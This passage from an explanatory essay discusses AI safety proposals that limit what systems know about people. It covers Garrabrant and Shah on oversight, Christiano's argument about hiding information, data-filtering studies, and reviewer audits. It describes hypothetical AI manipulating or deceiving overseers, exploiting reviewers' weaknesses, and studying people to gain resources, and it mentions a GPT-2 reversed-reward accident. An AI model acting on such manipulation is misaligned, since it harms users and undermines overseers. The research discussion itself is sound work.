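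Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thinks the loss of independence matters far less than designing the system well. Shah also points out that a system can't satisfy people's preferences without some information about them, so a useful system can never be entirely independent of its reviewers.

### Distance from manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A faulty system still acts on what it knows about people, and the worst errors may be those that make it use that knowledge against them. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A coding error reversed the reward, and because raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write only that.

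An accurate model of human psychology would help a system predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its behavior. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think that a system that models people well is only a small step from one that manipulates them.

Garrabrant later gave a different main reason, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant said that two systems are close, in the sense that matters, when an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart. With perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. A ban on thinking about people at all would therefore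 be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

### What such a system could do

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to see how to put such a system to good use. It might prove theorems or design new manufacturing methods, but people would still have to use these results to create a better future. They would also have to state each task precisely without the system's help in working out what they meant, and explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about.

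Information about people is also hard to exclude. A transit system is for human passengers, so describing a task that involves one reveals something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain clues about the people who chose them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human writing and video.

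Some systems already do impressive work with little knowledge of people. Garrabrant and Shah mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that play Go. Ineffable Intelligence, a company led by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, is attempting something more ambitious. It is building systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data, according to Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver has long favored reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The company's stated aim is scientific discovery, not protection from manipulation, and a system that learned this way could still learn about people once it started working with them.

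Systems that don't model people could also be outcompeted by those that do, because modeling people may be the best way to do many jobs. Shah makes this argument in terms of the number of behaviors a system might adopt. Each bit of information about what people want halves that number, so picking out one behavior in a million takes about 20 bits. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits. Shah concludes that the most useful systems will be those with the most information about what people want, and that having this information amounts to understanding people.

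Shah concluded that the proposal could help only in unusual circumstances, such as strong international coordination or one developer being far ahead of its rivals. When a reader of the conversation asked why companies would choose these methods over whatever was cheapest and fastest, Shah replied that both speakers knew about the incentives. Shah guessed that Garrabrant would say every plan involves some hard step.

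### Oversight teaches a system about its overseers

In the conversation Bensinger published, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if people train it, while one that sells products has to learn about customers. Shah therefore favored directing AI toward science and engineering and away from marketing, and thought this was compatible with training by human feedback.

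Garrabrant replied that a system learns about people from oversight itself. Overseers reveal little about themselves if they check only whether an answer is correct, but much more if they also judge the reasoning behind it, because there is no known standard of good reasoning independent of human judgment. Shah accepted this and called it a change of view. Shah guessed, using admittedly invented numbers, that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only 1% more.

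Giving a system feedback on its reasoning teaches it about the people it might deceive, but without that feedback, it may learn to think in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant was unsure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both.

Shah also expected an AI's ignorance of people to protect them only up to a point. A system somewhat more intelligent than people might be unable to deceive them if it knew little about them. A far more intelligent one that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the people around it, and might learn what it needed very quickly. Both speakers thought that confining AI to science was unlikely to be enough to make the future safe. Shah thought the approach based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with any existing plan and wanted to keep more options open.

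### Hiding facts from a capable learner

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considered a related reason to limit what a system knows about people. Suppose people train a system by rewarding answers they believe are correct. The system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what people would say. Both strategies earn the same reward until people are wrong about something. If the system knew too little about people to predict their answers, training might teach it to answer honestly.

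In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) doubts that withholding information about people would work. A system with no such information couldn't reuse a model of people to answer questions, but some information will almost inevitably leak. Tools, buildings and other human artifacts reveal how their makers think, and the training answers show how people understand the world. Christiano also objects more broadly to making safety depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable learner, and would prefer methods that work even if the system understands people well.

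Experiments support part of this objection. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model inferred that the city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. So deleting every direct statement of a fact may not hide it.

However, removing data can work well when the topic is narrow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and passages from the training text of language models. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The method became more effective as the models grew, though the largest was small by current standards.

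The gaps can also be hard to fill later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained a model to do badly on it. To catch up with an unfiltered model, that model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as one whose data had only been filtered.

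Human psychology is much harder to remove from training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Almost every novel and advertisement contains information about what people fear, want and fall for. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A system trained without psychology might similarly learn about people from its conversations with users.

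Martin Skladany, a law professor, proposes a narrower ban in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. He wants lawmakers to keep research on neuroscience and behavioral economics out of training data, with exceptions for some medical and educational systems. The banned topics would include loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. He concedes that AI might rediscover such weaknesses from how people communicate. The ban could still deprive a system of refined manipulation techniques, but it might also make an assistant worse at warning users about them. None of the filtering experiments covered psychology or measured persuasion.

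Another option is to let AI systems keep their knowledge of people but remove the incentive to exploit it. LawZero, an AI safety organization, proposes a system that only estimates how likely events are. Its training would reward good explanations of the evidence and never the real-world effects of its answers, so it could know a great deal about people without being rewarded for influencing them. Companies that train on clicks or ratings do reward their systems for affecting users.

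### What carries over to knowledge of one person

Language models already learn a lot about people in general from human writing. Zhu, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in three experiments on foreign-policy decisions in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026). One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulated participants reacted in the same direction as real people in all three experiments when deciding alone, and in five of six comparisons when deciding in groups.

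Models' knowledge of people has limits. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions did not consistently match people's after the researchers reworded the questions. Models also tend to misjudge the size of an effect even when they predict its direction correctly. But a manipulator that can try many messages and keep the ones that work mainly needs a good first guess.

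Predicting individuals is harder. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave models part of each person's records and tested how well they predicted the person's other answers and choices. Leading general-purpose models averaged 39% to 42% accuracy across 29 areas of behavior, and a model trained specially for the task reached 50%. The specially trained model's estimates of traits and moods correlated with people's own reports at 0.39 on average, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation between people. Much about an individual therefore remains uncertain even with some of their records. Without those records, a system has to rely on what people generally do or what the person tells it.

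The argument about independent audits also applies to what a system knows about individuals. In the restaurant example, the user's approval is better evidence that the advice is good if the assistant doesn't know that the user likes agreement. Suppose three professional reviewers, chosen at random and unknown to the system, check its work separately. A trick that works on 2% of people has only an 8 in a million chance of fooling all three. If the system knows each reviewer and can write to them separately, it can use a different trick on each, and adding reviewers gives much less protection.

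A trick that works on 60% of people would fool all three reviewers about 22% of the time, even if the AI knew nothing about them. Limiting what the AI knows about each reviewer keeps one reviewer's weaknesses from affecting the others, but it doesn't protect them from weaknesses they share.

Garrabrant's point about oversight also applies here, though less strongly. As with other caps, an auditor can check a system's access to a user's file without having to recognize manipulation. But a chatbot has to understand the person it is talking to, so a rule can't forbid it to think about people altogether and can only govern where its information comes from.

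Christiano's objection is somewhat weaker when the secret is about one person. He draws on cryptography, where hiding a secret key is sounder than hiding how the cipher works. Human psychology is like the cipher's workings, because it is much the same everywhere and countless documents describe it, while a particular user's debts are more like a key. The data-processing inequality implies that even a far more intelligent system can't work out those debts if nothing it receives depends on them.

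If a user's message contains faint clues about debt, however, a better model may detect them where today's models don't. Designers should therefore base a cap on what the system receives, not on what current models can infer from it.

Knowledge of individual users is also easier to measure than knowledge of humans in general. In a comment on the same post, Christiano considers training a system so that a second program, the adversary, cannot extract the forbidden facts from the system's internal states. The test works only if the adversary doesn't already have those facts. This is a serious problem when the forbidden subject is what humans are like, because nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. But users differ from one another, so a tester can hide thousands of users' debts from the adversary, let it guess them from the system's internal states, and compare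 its guesses with the truth.
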